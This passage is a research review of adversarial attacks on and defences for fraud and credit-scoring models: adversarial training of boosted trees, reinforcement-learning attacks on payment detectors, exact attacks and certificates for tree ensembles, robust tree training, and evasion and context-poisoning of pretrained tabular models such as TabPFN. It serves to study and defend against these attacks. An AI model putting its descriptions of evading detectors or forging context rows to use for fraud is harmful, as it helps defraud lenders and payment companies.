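PGD does not work on boosted trees, so Melo and colleagues search for attacks by trial and error in three ways, using the model's scores. Random search tries many combinations of changes. Stochastic coordinate descent visits the fields one at a time in random order and keeps any change that improves the attack. Greedy search tries every allowed change to every field, keeps the best one, and repeats.

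With 500 tries per payment, random search did surprisingly well, succeeding on 20% to 80% of payments depending on the budget. Coordinate descent beat it only at the largest budget, while greedy search beat it at nearly every budget. The researchers left time shifts out of this comparison because including them made the search four times slower.

Training starts with an ordinary LightGBM model. The program attacks a share of the frauds in the training data and replaces them with their altered versions, still labelled as fraud. It then runs more rounds of boosting, in which the new trees also correct errors on altered frauds that the model scores as safe. The program runs a new attack on the validation data to see whether robustness has improved. If it has, the program repeats the process against the updated model.

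Melo and colleagues compared attacking at regular intervals during boosting with waiting until the model had stopped improving. They also varied the share of frauds attacked. All the versions ended up about equally robust, but attacking a larger share made the model robust sooner and lowered its performance on unaltered payments. They chose to attack 5% of frauds and to wait until the model stopped improving before each new round of attacks.

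The search keeps a change only if it makes the fraud harder to detect, so a model cannot perform better under attack than it does without an attack. The anomaly in the Twente study, where models ranked borrowers better when defaulters attacked, therefore cannot occur here.

### What the defence gained and what it cost

On the six test weeks, the undefended model's partial AUC fell quickly as the attacker's budget grew. It dropped by about 30% under moderately large attacks and was no better than random guessing under the most aggressive ones. The adversarially trained models' partial AUC fell much less.

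Training against a larger budget did not always make the model more robust. The model trained at a budget of 65 was about as robust as the one trained at 82, partly because both budgets allow a new card. The model trained at 30 was the most robust against small attacks. A payment company that expects thieves to adjust amounts and hide their location, but not to change cards for each purchase, would do better with the model trained at 30.

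Without an attack, the defended models scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary one in relative terms, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most. Partial AUC fell from 0.42 to about 0.40 or 0.39, so the defended models missed two or three more frauds in every 100. On the validation weeks, the best version trained at a budget of 30 had lost only about 1%. Melo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The loss may grow as payments become less like the training data, or the validation figure may be too favourable because the researchers used those weeks to choose the settings.

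The defence is worthwhile only if enough fraudsters attack. If it prevented the entire 30% loss, the 4% loss it causes would be offset once about 13% of frauds were attacks of that strength, and a 7% loss once about 23% were. The defended model also loses something under attack, so the real thresholds are higher. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that if a company overestimates the threat, its defence will cause missed frauds and false alarms every day.

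The study is stronger evidence than most because of its scale, production features and later test period, but all its attacks were simulated. Melo and colleagues varied the attack budget and the permitted changes, but do not report testing the defended models with a different search method. A better search might find more adversarial examples, and only a formal guarantee, which some methods offer for trees, could rule them out. The researchers also kept the LightGBM settings they had tuned for the undefended model, so retuning them for the defended models might reduce the loss of performance on clean data or improve robustness. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the data. Melo and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers would train a model before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour and measure its performance afterwards.

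### Attackers who cannot see a card's history

The simulated attacker in the Feedzai study sees the model's score after every attempt. A real thief usually learns only whether a payment went through, and even that can be misleading because, as Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out, investigators may block the card after the model has approved a payment. Cards also cost the thief money, and the company may update its model while the thief is learning about it.

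Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack for these conditions. The attacker chooses values for the fields they control, submits the payment and learns from the decision. The attack uses reinforcement learning, which makes successful choices more likely next time. The table shows the average success rate over the first 4,000 payments, on simulated data with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. A terminal is the point where a shop accepts cards.

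| Features outside the attacker's control | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 89% |
| Terminal history, hidden | 53% | 91% |
| Customer history, hidden | 74% | 92% |
| Both histories, hidden | 28% | 97% |

Hiding both histories protected the forest well, considering that the forest missed 18% of frauds even without an attack. Hiding them did not make the neural network safer. Less control cannot really help an attacker, so the rise from 89% to 97% probably means that the attack learned faster with fewer fields to set. Lunghi and colleagues did not test boosted trees, so it is unclear whether computed features would protect a model like Feedzai's as well as they protected the forest.

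In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) used industrial data to model fraudsters' actions according to the information they might have, and found that they know little about the past use of the cards they steal. Attacks tailored to each victim's history therefore seem less likely than attacks that try the same pattern on many cards.

### When fraud changes after training

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) come closer to the test Melo and colleagues suggested, though without adversarial training. They replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in chronological order. In week eight, 206 of the 235 frauds came from a coordinated burst. CatBoost, another kind of boosted-tree model, missed much of the burst even though its inputs included rolling summaries of past payments. Periodic retraining raised recall on the burst by only 9.2 percentage points, because confirmed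 fraud labels arrive weeks late.

A language model given a list of each customer's recent payments, with a short summary of their speed and amounts, caught 38.4 percentage points more of the burst than the original CatBoost model, despite having no labelled examples of the attack. But it caught 16.4 points fewer of 55 high-value frauds. Tan and colleagues suggest that fixed summaries may lead a model to rate customers with long histories as low-risk, whereas the list shows how the current payment differs from recent ones. The burst shows how quickly a trained model can start missing fraud, but not whether the fraudsters were responding to the model or whether training on simulated attacks would have helped.

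### Models that read the sequence itself

Payment companies are moving towards models that read past transactions directly. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) reads them this way, and *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from Ant International, combines transaction sequences with tabular features and links between accounts. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) cites several payment companies that report using similar models in production.

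With such a model, a tester can insert a changed payment into the sequence without estimating its effect on any summary, though features computed separately still need updating. An attacker also gains the option of adding payments. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) developed black-box attacks of this general kind, using a substitute model and a generator of plausible transactions. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues conclude that changing only a few records can alter such a model's prediction.

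The effect spreads further in models that use links between accounts. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), a money launderer redirects illicit transfers from one criminal account to another. This can change the model's predictions for honest transfers that the launderer never altered, because the model also uses nearby transfers to make each prediction.

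*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents PaySeqGen, a system that generates whole fraud sequences for training. It learns from real cases how fraudsters react to a declined payment, for instance by switching cards or trying a smaller amount. It then produces new sequences one payment at a time, with a simulated outcome after each. It imitates known behaviour rather than searching for the detector's weaknesses, as adversarial training does.

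The researchers added synthetic frauds equal to about 2.5% of the training data and tested four detectors on later payments from Ant International. They measured recall, the share of all fraud that fell among the 2% of payments each detector scored as riskiest. Recall rose by 1.6 percentage points for the company's own transformer and by 4.6 points for a model that uses links between payments. It fell by 1.6 points for another sequence model and barely changed for XGBoost, so the method offers little to a company that relies on boosted trees. In a 30-day live test on two production detectors, recall rose by 3.2 and 2.8 points. The system caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 for each additional fraud caught.

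## Decision trees trained or verified against bounded attackers

Decision trees allow a stronger test than searching for attacks, as Feedzai's researchers did with LightGBM. A tree ensemble divides all possible records into a finite number of regions and gives every record in a region the same score. A program can therefore, at least in principle, check every region within an attacker's reach and prove that none changes the decision. Training algorithms can also use this structure to account for the attacker when choosing each split in a tree.

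### Flat scores and transferred attacks

FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow in a decision tree, because its score changes only in jumps. For example, if a tree adds 0.3 to an applicant's risk score for incomes below 50,000 and 0.1 otherwise, raising income from 30,000 to 49,999 doesn't change the score. Attackers can still use MOEVA, greedy search and HopSkipJump, which don't need the model's gradients.

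An attacker can also train a different model that has gradients, attack that model, and try the altered records on the trees. *Foe for Fraud* tested this on the CCFD card payments, with logistic regression as the attacker's model and a random forest as the target. The logistic regression caught 92% of the test frauds, although only 17% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. FGSM with a budget of 2.2 per column cut the logistic regression's recall to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression missed, 34 (94%) also got past the forest, which had caught at least 95% of frauds before the attack.

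The 94% is 34 of the 36 altered frauds that had already fooled the logistic regression. The test set contains about 98 frauds, so FGSM targeted about 90, and 34 is about 38% of those. Both figures are relevant, because a thief with many stolen cards could discard the attempts that failed against the logistic regression and submit only the 36. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because both models learned from the same dataset and a shift of 2.2 in every anonymised column can cross many splits at once.

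Increasing the budget beyond 2.2 did not lower the logistic regression's recall any further, even though a linear score should keep falling as the budget grows. Rounding may be the cause. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a probability of exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. A better attack might have produced more examples to transfer. The experiment also doesn't show how well examples made with a neural network transfer to trees, or how boosted trees would have performed.

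### The exact attack

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest change to a record that makes an ensemble of trees misclassify it. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some of the unknowns restricted to whole numbers. A solver can find the best solution to such a programme or prove that none exists.

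Suppose a credit model asks whether income is below 40,000 and whether it is below 50,000. Each question gets a variable, p₁ or p₂, that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Anyone who earns less than 40,000 also earns less than 50,000, so the programme includes the rule

p₁ ≤ p₂.

Each end point of a tree, or leaf, also gets a variable, l, which is 1 if the altered record reaches that leaf. The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1, and further inequalities tie each leaf to the answers that lead to it. If v is the score stored in a leaf and t is the refusal threshold, an applicant seeking approval needs

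the sum of v × l over all leaves of all trees < t.

The solver looks for the smallest change that satisfies all of these constraints. It can compute the size of a change from the p variables, because the smallest move that changes an answer takes the column's value just past the threshold.

The programme can also include domain constraints if they are linear. For example, if loan purpose has three options, exactly two of its one-hot columns must be below 0.5. The instalment formula becomes linear only when the rate and term are fixed. At 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is about 0.0332 times the loan amount.

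No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the task is NP-complete even if the attacker accepts a change of any size. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". They turned each clause into a small tree that scores 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all gets a total score of 13, and one that breaks a single clause gets 12 − 13 = −1. A fast method for finding a positive score in any tree ensemble would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

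This is a worst case, and lenders' models may be much easier to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 images, the solver found the smallest change that fooled a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to fool, although their error rates were 0.25% or less.

The researchers then trained a boosted model on altered images, adding new ones in every round. The model became much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool with changes measured by the other three distances they tested. A lender that trains only against large changes to a few columns could similarly make its model easier to fool with small changes to many. The hardened model was also harder to analyse, and the solver had not finished after a day.

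*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that it can be much easier for a solver to decide whether any successful change exists within a fixed budget than to find the smallest one.

### One split by hand

In a hypothetical set of eight past borrowers, those who earned 30,000, 38,000, 41,000 and 49,000 defaulted, and those who earned 51,000, 51,500, 58,000 and 63,000 repaid. A split at 50,000 separates the two groups perfectly.

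Suppose an attacker can move each income by up to 2,000 in either direction. Three of the eight borrowers earn at least 48,000 but less than 52,000, so the attacker could push any of them across the split. In the worst case all three cross, and the split classifies only five borrowers correctly. A split at 45,000 always misclassifies the defaulter who earns 49,000, but nobody earns within 2,000 of it, so it classifies the other seven correctly with or without an attack.

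| Split | No attack | Any income can move by 2,000 either way | Defaulters can add up to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 45,000 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The last column is closer to how people lie on loan applications. Only the defaulter with an income of 49,000 can cross the 50,000 threshold, so splitting at 50,000 does as well as the other split under attack and better without one. Training against changes in both directions would have given up accuracy to guard against reliable borrowers understating their incomes.

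### Choosing splits for the worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a training algorithm that scores each possible split by its worst-case performance and keeps the best. The paper illustrates the need for this with a ten-point example in which a split's accuracy falls from 80% to 0% when every point can move a little.

There are too many cases to check them all. Three uncertain borrowers can fall on the two sides of a split in eight ways, and 30 can do so in more than a billion. The algorithm therefore checks only four cases: the uncertain borrowers all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

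The worst attack may not be among these four cases. Suppose the borrower on 51,000 had also defaulted, and the lender refuses everyone left of the 50,000 split and approves everyone right of it. The most damaging attack moves the borrowers on 49,000 and 51,500 across the split and leaves the one on 51,000 in place. This causes three errors, while each of the four cases causes at most two.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 2019) instead place the uncertain records one at a time, each on the side that makes the split look worse. This method can find mixed attacks like the one above. On four standard datasets, the smallest change that fooled their boosted trees was on average 1.25 times as large as for trees trained with the four cases, and 2.78 times as large as for ordinary trees.

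They also let the allowed change differ by column and direction. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each column as negligible, low, medium or high, and the attacker gets a wider range where the cost is lower:

allowed values of column j = [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ].

For stated income, a lender might set h at 20,000 and l at 0. These limits apply to each column separately, so they don't cap the attacker's total cost. In the case study, which was about malicious links on Twitter, the best model raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinary model. Allowing wider changes in training usually lowered accuracy and increased false alarms, and didn't always make the model more robust.

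### Attackers described by rules

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker with a list of rules and a total budget. Each rule specifies which values of a column it applies to, how far the attacker can move them, and how much of the budget this uses. The attacker can combine rules in any order until the budget runs out.

For each possible split, TREANT sorts the training records into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those whose side depends on the attacker. It then chooses the predictions for the two sides that minimise

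the loss on the left group + the loss on the right group + the sum, over the uncertain records, of the larger of the two possible losses.

With common loss functions, a numerical solver can minimise this directly, so the algorithm doesn't need to list the attacker's combinations.

As a tree grows, a later split on one branch can make the other branch more attractive to an attacker, so that the earlier calculation no longer describes the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues' TREANT adds constraints that rule this out. In a worked example with seven records, a second split raised the loss under attack from 3.70 to 3.75 without the constraints, but lowered it to 3.00 with them.

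One of their tests used records of 30,000 credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted. The attacker could reduce a recent payment delay by a month, lower the September bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars, or raise the credit limit by 20,000. Each change used 10 points of the attacker's budget and applied only within certain ranges. The table gives ROC AUC under attack when training and testing used the same budget. Adversarial boosting is Kantchelian and colleagues' method with a stronger attack.

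| Budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees (four cases) | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 30 | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.745 |
| 40 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.744 |
| 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Calzavara and colleagues describe TREANT's loss of performance without an attack as slight, and show those results in a plot, not a table. Under attack with a budget of 60, TREANT's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 77.7% and 75.9% for the other two. Predicting that every customer will repay would be about 78% accurate.

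The attack tried every combination of changes that could matter to the trees, so the figures are close to the worst case under these rules. But some of TREANT's advantage over adversarial boosting may come from its use of a random forest, since adversarial boosting used boosted trees and the researchers found that ordinary forests already resisted attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

The rules also poorly describe what a cardholder could do, since the bank itself records payment delays and sets credit limits. The researchers chose the columns after studying their importance and the distribution of their values, so the test is better evidence about the algorithm than about credit fraud.

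### Making categories indistinguishable

On fraud data, Kireev and colleagues made trees robust without changing how they are trained. They first trained a neural network to represent each category as a list of numbers (an embedding) that is robust to attack. They then merged categories whose embeddings were very close and trained the trees on the result. The merging is needed because a tree can split between two values however close they are. If Gmail and Yahoo addresses share one embedding, no split can separate them, so a thief gains nothing by switching between them.

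The table gives accuracy on balanced data, with the same dollar budgets as their neural network tests. "Defended" models use the merged embeddings.

| Dataset and budget | Model | No attack, ordinary | No attack, defended | Attack, ordinary | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% | 79.3% | 53.9% | 78.5% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% | 81.0% | 48.0% | 81.0% |
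| BAF, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 67.5% |
| BAF, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% | 65.8% | 42.8% | 65.8% |
| Simulated cards, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Simulated cards, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% | 73.4% | 55.2% | 66.7% |

If all errors count equally, the defence reduces LightGBM's total errors on IEEE-CIS when more than about 7% of potential attackers attack. The threshold is about 25% on BAF and 57% on the simulated cards.

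Kireev and colleagues also trained random forests with the four-case method. No attack in the test lowered their accuracy, but it was only 69.0% on IEEE-CIS and 61.3% on BAF before any attack. The method limits how far each column's value can move, so it cannot account for the different prices of email domains.

### What a certificate guarantees

The attack in those tests was a greedy search, so the defended figures could fall under a better one. A certificate removes that doubt. For a record x and a stated set S(x) of permitted changes, it proves that

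F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x),

where F is the model's decision. An exact solver gives such a proof when it finds that the attacker's programme has no solution.

A quicker method is to bound each tree separately. Suppose a refused applicant scores 0.30 above the threshold, and the permitted changes can lower the scores from the three trees by at most 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08. The total can fall by at most 0.23, so the applicant would still be refused. If the applicant scored only 0.20 above the threshold, the bound wouldn't show whether the changes could reverse the refusal, because the trees' largest falls might not be possible together. For example, one might require a higher income and another a lower one.

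The proof covers only the stated set of changes. A certificate for income changes of up to 2,000 does not cover a forged payslip that adds 20,000, or a change to a column that the tester wrongly marked as immutable. If the set is too wide, the lender may give up accuracy to protect against changes that no applicant could make. A certified decision can also be wrong, since a model's approval of an applicant who later defaults can be provably stable.

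Each certificate covers one record, so certifying 10,000 past applications does not establish whether the next one is robust. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, assess the whole model. They divide the input space into regions at the trees' thresholds. Two income thresholds and two debt-ratio thresholds, for example, give 3 × 3 = 9 regions. The tester chooses which columns can change, how many thresholds a change can cross, and how large a difference in score matters. Their tool, XCount, then estimates how many regions contain records whose score could change by more than that amount.

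Earlier tools looked for a single example of such a change, which almost any large model might contain. XCount's estimate comes with a stated margin of error and probability of being within it. Naik and colleagues designed XCount mainly to test fairness, using columns such as gender or age, but a lender could select the columns that applicants control.

They tested it on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, and it was about ten times as fast as the alternatives. But the count treats a region with no real applicants the same as one with thousands, so a lender would still need to weight each region by how many applicants fall into it.

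### Do monotonic constraints help?

Many credit models already include monotonic constraints, which require the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a column's value rises. For instance, predicted risk may never rise with income. XGBoost and LightGBM enforce this while building the trees, by rejecting splits that would break the rule and limiting the values in the leaves, so the constraint holds for every possible input. For neural networks, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) warns that checking only the records in a dataset is not enough, because violations can lie between them.

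The constraint rules out one kind of attack, because reporting a lower income can never reduce the risk score. Without it, a quirk in the trees might let an applicant who earns 51,000 get approved by reporting 49,500.

It can also make verification easy. Suppose an applicant can change income by up to 2,000 and the share of credit in use by up to five percentage points, and the model is monotonic in both. The lowest risk score then occurs at the highest permitted income and the lowest permitted credit use, so a lender needs to score only that record. If the model still refuses it, no permitted change can win approval. This works for any number of trees, as long as the model is monotonic in every column the applicant can change. If the record breaks a domain constraint, the test may be too strict, but it will not miss an attack.

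The constraint does not stop an applicant from overstating income, because it requires the model never to penalise a higher figure. It protects a column only when the changes that are easy to make cannot improve the attacker's result. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on malware, where attackers can easily add features to a program but struggle to remove them. A detector is then hard to evade if adding features never lowers its malware score. In lending, a similar constraint on the number of recently opened accounts would stop applicants from improving their scores by opening more.

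Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much the constraints reduce accuracy on five credit datasets with three boosting programs. On Lending Club loans, constraining three of the eight columns lowered ROC AUC by an average of 0.1% in relative terms. On data about Polish company bankruptcies, constraining 41 of 64 columns lowered it by 2.4%, and PR-AUC fell by 14% to 16%. A large consumer lender may therefore lose almost no accuracy by using the constraints. Koklev ran no attacks, so how much the constraints reduce successful manipulation in practice remains to be measured.

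## Pretrained tabular models, attacked and defended

A lender has to train a tree ensemble or an ordinary neural network on its own past loans before using it to score applicants. Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN and TabICL, also called tabular foundation models, don't need this training. They take past loans and a new application as input and classify the application. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with valid records. On Lending Club loans, the share of bad loans that the models caught fell from about 60% to about 10%, and XGBoost also ended at about 10%.

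### Reading past loans at the time of decision

The developer trains the network once, on a large number of synthetic tables, so that it learns how to infer a label from labelled examples. A lender then supplies a set of past loans with known outcomes, called the context, and a new application x. The network computes

h(x | X, Y, θ),

where X holds the context rows, Y their labels and θ the network's weights. An ordinary model stores what it learned from the lender's data in θ. Here θ is the same for every user, and the lender's data enter only through X and Y.

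The last step in TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, is a weighted vote, as Alparslan (2026) explains in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The network gives each context row a weight based on how well it matches the new row, and the weights add up to 1. If the context has two defaulted loans with weights of 0.35 and 0.20, and three repaid loans with weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the predicted probability of default is 0.55. TabICL instead compares the new row with the context, condenses the new row into a list of numbers, and uses a small network to turn that list into a prediction.

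These models have improved quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, gives a limit of a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 10,000 rows and 500 columns for version 2. It also reports that pretrained models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate on standard benchmarks. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still did better on large tables and when the test records came later than the training records, as they do in fraud detection.

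An attacker can still alter an application, as with any other model, but anyone who can write to the context can also change the model's behaviour without touching its weights. Secrecy also offers less protection because Prior Labs publishes the weights of its core model, and an outsider may lack only the lender's context. Defenders can also change the context instead of retraining the network.

### Credit results

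Djilani and colleagues tested TabPFN version 2 and TabICL with contexts of up to 10,000 rows. The attacker had full knowledge of the weights and the context but could not change the context. The attacks were CAPGD, which follows gradients, and CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, both with an L2 budget of 0.5. As in TabularBench, "accuracy" means the share of charged-off loans that the model flags. These are the LCLD results for the pretrained models, two tree models and STG, the most robust of the five ordinary networks.

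| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | – | 27.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | – | 10.3% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabPFN version 2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. On these loans, that is true only in comparison with the two most robust models, STG and the random forest. The other four ordinary networks fell to 5.6% or less under CAA, much as in the earlier attack study. The earlier attack studies on LCLD left out boosted trees, but the XGBoost figure shows that a valid attack can defeat them about as thoroughly as it defeats most neural networks.

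The pretrained models caught fewer bad loans than XGBoost even before the attack because they were more lenient. They ranked borrowers almost as well, with ROC AUCs of 0.712 and 0.714 against XGBoost's 0.721. TabPFN would refuse about 30% of good borrowers and XGBoost about 36%, judging by the published accuracy and recall. A stricter threshold would probably raise the share of bad loans TabPFN catches, both with and without an attack.

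TabPFN's robust accuracy on LCLD dropped sharply as the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 past loans, while TabICL's hardly changed.

An appendix adds a second credit dataset, HELOC, which contains homeowners' credit histories and whether they paid on time over two years. CAA cut the share of bad borrowers caught from 73.5% to 0.3% for TabPFN and from 70.9% to 10.9% for TabICL. The paper doesn't describe HELOC's domain constraints or say which columns the attacker could change, so part of the drop may come from changes that no applicant could make.

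### Other data and a newer version

On phishing addresses, CAA lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 97.1% to 25.2% and TabICL's from 96.7% to 20.2%. On hospital records, both models' accuracy fell from 70–76% to about 31%. A longer attack could lower the phishing figures further, since extending the evolutionary search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved robust accuracy. CAPGD alone left TabICL at 82.9% on the phishing data, so testing with gradient attacks alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

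Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the later TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on network-intrusion data. They built each attack against a substitute network and compared it with random noise of the same size. On one dataset, the attack fooled TabPFN-2.5 up to 38 percentage points more often than noise did, and XGBoost up to 38.5 points more often. At the largest budget, half a standard deviation per column, TabICL failed almost as often under noise as under attack, so its high failure rate there reflects sensitivity to any change of that size more than the effectiveness of the attack. The attacks could change every column without domain constraints, so these results are weak evidence of what a borrower could do. Tests on loan data could still include the noise comparison with little extra work.

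### Putting attacked loans into the context

Djilani and colleagues adapted adversarial training to these models in two ways. The first trains the weights on attacked rows, as for an ordinary network. The second, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and looks for a better context X′:

minimise over X′ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(h(x + δ | X′, Y, θ), y) ].

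The program keeps a clean copy of the context and splits the rows into five parts. It treats the rows in one part as new applications and attacks them while the model uses the other four parts as context. It then replaces those rows in the context with the attacked versions, keeping their correct labels. After doing this for all five parts, it splits the rows differently and starts again, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the clean rows, so the changes never accumulate beyond the defence budget of 0.3.

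Suppose a borrower who later defaulted had asked for 10,000 dollars, and the attack finds that a request for 9,000 would have got past the model. The context now contains the 9,000-dollar request, labelled as a default, so the next risky applicant who makes the same change resembles a known default.

The table gives the share of bad loans or borrowers caught.

| Model | Defence | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, CAA | HELOC, no attack | HELOC, CAA |
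|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | None | 59.7% | 9.0% | 73.5% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN version 2 | Context, using CAA | 60.4% | 41.2% | 73.7% | 35.4% |
| TabPFN version 2 | Context, using CAPGD | 55.8% | 14.7% | 68.8% | 7.4% |
| TabPFN version 2 | Weights, using CAA | 62.7% | 12.0% | 74.5% | 0.1% |
| TabICL | None | 59.6% | 10.2% | 70.9% | 10.9% |
| TabICL | Context, using CAA | 60.3% | 39.6% | 72.5% | 40.8% |
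| TabICL | Context, using CAPGD | 58.8% | 20.8% | 66.5% | 10.8% |
| TabICL | Weights, using CAA | 54.4% | 20.4% | 73.9% | 7.2% |

Changing the context raised robust accuracy under CAA by about 30 points or more on both credit datasets, even though the test allowed larger changes than the defence was designed for. Performance without an attack barely fell: ROC AUC on LCLD went from 0.712 to 0.710 for TabPFN and stayed at 0.714 for TabICL, and on HELOC each model lost about 0.01.

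How well the defence works depends on the attack used to build its context. On HELOC, TabPFN with a context built by CAPGD still caught 67.9% of bad borrowers under CAPGD, almost as many as without an attack, but only 7.4% under CAA. Even the version built with CAA may be less robust than it appears, because the paper does not report a longer attack search against the defended models.

Training the weights helped much less, and sometimes did harm. This is weak evidence against the approach in general, because Djilani and colleagues used a learning rate so small that the weights may have barely changed.

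How the defended models compare with adversarially trained networks depends on the dataset. On LCLD, the two networks that gained most in TabularBench, TabTransformer and RLN, stayed well ahead of both pretrained models under CAA, while the other three networks did much worse. On HELOC, both pretrained models beat every network except TabNet, which flagged all borrowers. Of the networks they beat, RLN came closest, with 24.5%.

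The CAPGD version of the defence took about two hours for TabPFN on LCLD and 75 minutes for TabICL. The paper gives no separate time for the CAA version, which is the one that works. The evolutionary search accounts for more than 90% of CAA's computation. A lender that regularly adds new loans to the model's context would presumably have to repeat the procedure, losing some of the convenience of a model that needs no training.

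The paper also proves that the procedure settles on a stable context. The proof assumes that each replacement lowers the expected loss under attack, which is what a lender would want to establish. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly, which Djilani and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

### Attacks that carry over to conventional models

An attacker who cannot examine the target model can easily use a pretrained one as a substitute, since the pretrained model needs only some labelled rows. Loans altered to fool TabPFN lowered XGBoost's accuracy on LCLD from 67.9% to 32.7% and the random forest's from 64.6% to 30.8%.

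But conventional substitutes could do more damage. Loans altered to fool one of the ordinary neural networks left XGBoost at 10.2% and the forest at 6.5%. On the hospital data, the two pretrained models were the best substitutes for attacking XGBoost, but only by a few points. Pretrained models therefore make transfer attacks more convenient but not consistently stronger. STG resisted nearly all the transferred loans.

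The forest's 6.5% is well below the 27.5% that a direct attack left it with in the first table, so that attack must have missed many valid changes that would have worked.

Djilani and colleagues also measured how much keeping the context secret helps. An attacker with TabPFN's weights and its exact LCLD context reduced the model's accuracy to 9.2%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% on average when the attacker instead had a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same source, and to 46.0% when the attacker had a tenth of the real context. Secrecy helps, but it did not stop an attacker who had similar data. Lending Club's records are public, but most lenders' are not, so an outsider attacking another lender would usually have a poorer sample.

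### Forged rows in the context

Changing the context is a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack. Alparslan tested a simple form of it on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, in which the attacker replaces a few context rows with exact copies of one target row, each with the wrong label. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction.

| Data | Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
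|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabICLv2 | 3% | 20% | 90% |
| Credit | TabPFN-3.5 | 15% | 39% | 73% |
| Card payments (CCFD) | TabICLv2 | 55% | 93% | 100% |
| Card payments (CCFD) | TabPFN-3.5 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Polish bankruptcies | TabICLv2 | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| Polish bankruptcies | TabPFN-3.5 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 30 datasets | TabICLv2 | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| Average of 30 datasets | TabPFN-3.5 | 65% | 90% | 97% |

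The same copies reversed almost no predictions when they carried the correct label, so the false label caused the effect. Only five of the 30 target rows in the card-payment test were frauds, so that result mostly concerns legitimate payments.

In TabPFN-3.5, one forged row rarely has enough weight to determine the prediction by itself. When a forged row reversed the prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average. Genuine rows of the wrong class received another 45%, about four times their share before the attack.

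The same forged rows also affected conventional models trained on them. One copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's and 1.8% of logistic regression's. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that several kinds of context corruption hurt an ordinary network refitted on the same rows at least as much as they hurt the pretrained models. Two attacks that targeted how TabPFN and TabICL compare rows hurt those models more than the ordinary network.

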